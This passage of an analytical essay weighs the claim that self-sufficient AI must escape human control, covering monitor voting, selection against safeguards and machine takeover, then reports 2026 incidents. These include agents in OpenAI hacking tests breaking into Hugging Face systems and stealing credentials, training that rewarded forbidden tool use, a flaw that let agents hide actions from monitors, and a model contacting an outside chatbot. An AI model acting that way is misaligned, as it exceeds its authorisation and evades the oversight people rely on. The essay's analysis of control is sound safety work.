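A claim that something is impossible for any system needs a proof, but Petillo's post *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* doesn't include one. In the comments, he says the claim that an AI's complexity outgrows its capacity for control depends on complicated mathematics that he doesn't understand well enough to write about. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen replied that there was no point in presenting the formal reasoning until people understood the overall argument. Ellen has said elsewhere that he never claimed to have a mathematical proof, only that Landry had worked out his reasoning in a formal notation.

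In the same comments, Landry appeals to one mathematical result, apparently Rice's theorem. The theorem implies that no program can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property. Landry argues that this applies to AI because staying safe is a property of a system's behaviour, and nobody can predict what a learning system will learn.

However, Rice's theorem rules out only a test that works on all programs. Engineers can still build a particular program and prove something about it. A program that can only add two numbers, for instance, will never send an email. Landry would have to show that nobody can verify any self-sufficient AI. He also claims that even an approximate answer is impossible within a useful time, which goes beyond the theorem.

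The project description *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* invited volunteers to help construct a mathematical proof, so evidently none existed yet. The futurist Anders Sandberg agreed to work on it after eight hours of conversation in which Landry's side explained the model.

*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes Sandberg's proposal to represent the AI and its controller as simple functions that work on ones and zeros. The functions would differ in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix their inputs. Changing a single input to a very hashy function can completely change the output, so a controller can't easily predict the output without running the function. The model could show how quickly the effort needed to control the AI rises as the AI becomes more complex. Someone would then have to show that real robots and factories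 behave like these functions.

Related academic work supports weaker conclusions. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A lack of full predictability doesn't necessarily lead to harm, since people can't fully predict their doctors either and most patients come to no harm.

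A post on Redwood Research's blog by Westover, Khandelwal and a co-author considers a similar drift in AI systems that people keep modifying. An AI might need long-term memory to learn about new research topics, for example, and adding it could cause new problems. After enough changes, the system might become misaligned even if people selected each change for doing well on imperfect safety tests. The post presents this as a hypothesis that doesn't always hold, whereas Ellen says drift towards extinction is unavoidable.

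### Could the machines police themselves?

Critics point out that error correction can make accidental changes extremely rare, which would leave selection almost no variation to act on. Ellen replies in *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* that error correction works for flipped bits but not for problems such as computer viruses, false statements by neural networks or the side effects of automated factories. He is right that it can't remove all variation, since a system that learns is meant to change. A checksum can confirm that a new skill was copied exactly, but not that using it is safe.

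An AI could instead keep its goals fixed while it learned about everything else, by storing several identical copies of the goals and comparing them. Ellen objects that a controller can make errors too, so it needs another controller to correct it, and so on forever. Comparing copies avoids this endless chain, at least for preserving the text of the goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will apply the text sensibly in circumstances nobody foresaw.

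A commenter called Dakara proposes many layers of defence, with monitors that watch the system and one another and vote to replace any that malfunction. If ten independent monitors each missed 10% of harmful changes, all ten would miss only one harmful change in ten billion. But if they shared a blind spot that hid one in a thousand, adding more monitors with the same blind spot would not bring the failure rate below that. The proposal therefore depends on making monitors that fail in different ways.

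Another critic said small errors don't have to add up to a disaster. A defender of the thesis replied by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight of that type of plane. The accident shows that inspectors can miss a vital detail. But regulators then grounded similar planes and had them checked, so it is also an example of people finding and correcting an error before it caused a crash.

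Ellen's more troubling objection to self-policing is that selection would favour machines without it. Human immune systems lasted because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, but a system that protected people from machines would use up resources without helping the machines multiply. However, machines without this system would first have to appear and spread faster than the remaining defences removed them. The thesis has to prove that this would happen, so Ellen can't assume it.

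Dakara also suggests that an AI that cared about people could foresee the danger and avoid it, for example by refusing to automate some of the work it relied on, or by helping people for 20 years and then destroying itself. Petillo answers that someone else would probably build an AI without these restraints. That is a reasonable worry about competition, but it is no longer an argument that a safe system is impossible in principle.

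### Could machines learn restraint?

Mitchell Porter, another critic, points out that societies sometimes choose not to exploit weaker species. His example is India, where people could eat many more cattle than they do, but the Hindu majority has protected them. An AI civilization might similarly have a strong taboo against damaging the living world.

Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is very short in evolutionary terms, and that some people in India do slaughter or export cows. But he also expects machines to wipe out humanity within a few hundred years, so a taboo that lasted 4,000 years would be quite reassuring. He could say that machines evolve faster. But if a human generation takes 25 years and a hardware generation takes five, 4,000 years covers 160 human generations, while 500 years covers only 100 hardware generations, though software could change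 much more often.

Ellen's other reply is better. Cattle and people need nearly the same air, water and temperatures, so people can protect cattle without giving up a livable environment, whereas machines might have to give up conditions that suit them to protect people. He adds that almost every part of the machine population would have to show restraint, because even a small group that kept growing in ways that harmed people could eventually kill everyone. Such widespread restraint wouldn't be necessary if the rest of the population could stop the group.

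### Do machines need a world that would kill us?

Ellen's main example of incompatible needs is that silicon melts above 1,400°C and chips run best when cold, while human bodies need something close to room temperature. But only the inside of a furnace has to be extremely hot, and people already live near chip factories. To make the Earth unlivable, the machines' heat, waste or use of land would have to spread far beyond their buildings.

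Machines could tolerate much more of this than we can. They don't breathe, and metal corrodes more slowly in dry air with little oxygen. They could change the air without intending to, as microbes did in the Great Oxidation. Machines could also crowd people out by covering farmland with solar panels. Petillo points out that people have a strong reason to limit the damage they do to nature, since they depend on it. Self-sufficient machines wouldn't have that reason.

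Ellen also cites the growth of energy use over the past thousand years and says that, if it continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. At 3% a year, energy use would grow about 136,000-fold in 400 years. This projection leaves out whatever would stop the growth, like a calculation of when one bacterium's descendants would outweigh the Earth. Ordinary chips also fail well below the melting point of lead, so machines would have reason to keep the planet cooler. That might not save people, who would die at much lower temperatures than the machines would fail.

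Some technology might need much gentler conditions. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) argues that technology can last only if it works within the same limits as life, which include ordinary temperatures and pressures and the reuse of materials. It gives design rules but doesn't describe a working industry that could make AI chips this way. If such an industry is possible, though, machines wouldn't have to need conditions that people can't live in. Ellen accepts that the thesis would apply only partly, or not at all, to bioengineered creatures that did the work of AI.

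A critic quoted in *The Control Problem* notes that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen responds that this objection is about what machines might plan, while his argument is about the physical effects of their parts. Growth in space wouldn't by itself prevent growth on Earth, but the possibility weakens the claim that machines would have to take over every habitable place here.

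### How long would it take, and what could settle the question?

Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why selection would work faster on machines than it has on living things. Code spreads quickly between standardised computers, factories can make new hardware in days or months, and the first self-sufficient machines would start with abilities people had already built. But Ellen says he can't calculate the actual rates. Without them, 500 years is a guess, and the process could take so long that it would hardly matter.

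The process would begin only once machines were self-sufficient, and forecasts for that range from a few years away to never. Ellen doesn't expect anything like fully autonomous AI in the next few years. He also mentions an argument that it may never arrive, because companies may find people cheaper and more adaptable than a fully automated supply chain. As long as people make the parts, they can change a harmful design even if the AI can't.

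Researchers could test parts of the thesis much sooner. They could simulate a population of self-repairing machines that learn, have a controller try to keep the surroundings within safe limits, and make both the machines and the controller more complex. If the controller kept failing even with plenty of computing power and independent monitors, that would make the thesis more credible. In automated factories, engineers could look for harmful side effects that spread from one design to the next despite attempts to remove them.

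Landry and Ellen's claim covers every possible self-sufficient system, so a single counterexample would refute it. It would be enough to prove, under realistic assumptions about sensors, wear and accidents, that one such system could keep learning and replacing its parts while staying within safe limits. A toy system that stayed safe in a simple simulation would show only that selection doesn't always defeat control. A proof that control fails in Sandberg's model would strongly support the claim only if real machines had to be as hard to predict as the functions in the model.

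## Can people stop a loop that has started?

AI companies had to stop their own systems several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how well people can control the loops that already exist. Nobody can yet test whether people could control self-sufficient machines.

Human intervention is a form of negative feedback. To stop a loop in AI, people have to notice the problem, have the authority to act, and make the action take effect within about one turn of the loop. Even then, if one company slows down, its rivals may cancel out the effect by speeding up.

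### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never meant to release. On July 8, agents got onto the internet without permission, then looked for answers to the test at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on parts of Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

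Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on July 13, as Dubach recounts in a blog post. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the tests. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, 17 days after the agents first reached the internet, but staff found one more version from the same family of models still running on July 29.

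OpenAI had noticed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced it to the hacking tests, but those on call advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI shut down a shared service that the agents had taken over, but restarted the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Stopping the tests on June 27 might have prevented the break-in.

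OpenAI also found a small runaway feedback loop in the model's training. Agents that used tools or connections they weren't meant to use sometimes completed their tasks, and the training rewarded them for it. This behaviour became more common during one training run, and nobody corrected it at the time.

### The pauses and restarts

After the break-in, OpenAI suspended much of the research that let its most capable models run code or reach the internet, then decided project by project what could resume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI says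 the pause did not halt all research.

The second pause began on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to contact a chatbot outside the company. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this time a monitor, another AI model that watches the one in training, caught it. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on October 1 (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* says OpenAI considers this the responsible approach for now.

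Outsiders have only partly checked these repairs. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic has paused work too. It stopped some external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November, it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January.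 The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says they will make up for part of the delay.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on November 17.

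According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratories or no longer training more advanced ones. Only stopping training would prevent the next turn of the research loop. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse but does little to slow the loop, because the company can still use the model. It could even strengthen the loop if research got the chips that would otherwise have served customers.

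### Why companies keep going

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by pausing for six weeks. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

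In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The policy is therefore least likely to lead to a pause when competitors are close. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it did later that year, but outsiders can't count on it.

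Slowing down can also reduce the revenue and investment a company can spend on chips for its next model. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) notes that OpenAI's August pause came while investors were complaining about its growth. Its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, so it now has shareholders to satisfy as well.

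Still, a pause at one laboratory can stop the loop even if a rival keeps working. In the earlier example of two laboratories that learn from each other, the effect of an improvement grows by 10% per cycle while both are working, but if one stops, the effect shrinks by 20% per cycle in the other. With three such laboratories, the remaining two could keep the loop going.

### Proposals for a stronger brake

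*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or hacking from them. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier" and links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI employees. Employees could be important to any such plan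 because they may see a dangerous speed-up months before the public does.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes their commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. It might help people notice a problem, but it gives nobody outside a company the authority to stop one.

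In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, this would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also hold back models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

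He also wants companies to have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors, but this is the outlet's interpretation.

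The waiting period would directly lengthen the loop's generation time. If a new model takes six months, a 14-day wait would make the cycle about 8% longer, and a 90-day wait would make it about 50% longer. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, a 14-day wait would double it, and a 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. The wait would therefore have the most effect when the loop was fastest. But the previous model could continue to do research during the wait, and a company could keep improving the software around it.

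Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days per generation would add only 12 weeks in total, while waiting 90 days would add almost 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei himself thinks would be valuable.

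Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei's proposal would slow the loop, while theirs would limit how far it could go. Such limits work only if people can measure how close a system is to them.

All these proposals depend on outsiders being able to see what companies are doing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports embedded evaluators but says they haven't received the full access that companies promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory audits would force a company to change course unless the law specified the consequences of failing one.

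### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI could lead to more deaths from disease. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He opposes a complete stop partly for this reason and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies built two new models a year and made no progress for 60 to 90 days after each, they would lose four to six months a year, and their lead would be gone in one to three years. The actual loss would be smaller because other research would continue, but a long slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation or some other way to hold China back. Amodei favours limits on chip exports.

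On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). A few days earlier, he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without the president's support, a binding speed limit is unlikely to become law soon.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that AI companies don't need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself without a law, but not that every company would do the same with a rival close behind.

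Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei proposes giving officials a kill switch without explaining who would control those officials. He also warns, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that large companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the second objection but not the first.

Others suspect that the warnings are marketing. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". During OpenAI's August pause, some commentators asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly. Their concern was reasonable, because OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to restart.

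### What shorter turns would change

People stopped training runs in 2026, some for weeks. The models were running on their developers' own computers, and a new model still took months to build. The companies also chose what to pause, and much of their other research continued. The pauses are good evidence that people can interrupt a loop under these conditions, but weak evidence that they could interrupt a faster loop or one that has spread to other people's machines.

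OpenAI stopped the research model 28 days after the June 27 alarm. If a loop's effects grow by 10% per turn, then in 28 days they grow by about 1.5% when a turn takes six months and 14-fold when a turn takes a day.

OpenAI can now react much faster. Its monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that if they can't, they must pause the run immediately. Since November, a system named Control Room has been able to stop a model within 35 seconds of the decision to do so. The most advanced research models also stop if Control Room fails. Monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it.

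An hour would be quick enough even if a program's copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator, because their number would only slightly more than double. But a copy on a stolen or rented computer wouldn't need Control Room's permission to run, so stopping it would require the computer owner's cooperation.

The half-hour that staff have to decide would be too long for even faster loops. OpenAI's monitor can already signal Control Room to stop a model without waiting for a person. This lets the stopping mechanism keep pace with the loop, but people then have to trust one AI system to judge another, and both may miss the same problems.

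The research loop is harder to stop because no alarm goes off when progress becomes too fast. METR's staff needed weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models, with help from AI, were improving nearly twice as fast as before. If a new model took only days to build, several more generations could arrive before such an estimate was finished. Legislation takes even longer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A fixed waiting period would avoid part of this problem because it would apply to every model that was much more capable than its predecessors, without anyone first having to prove that progress was too fast.
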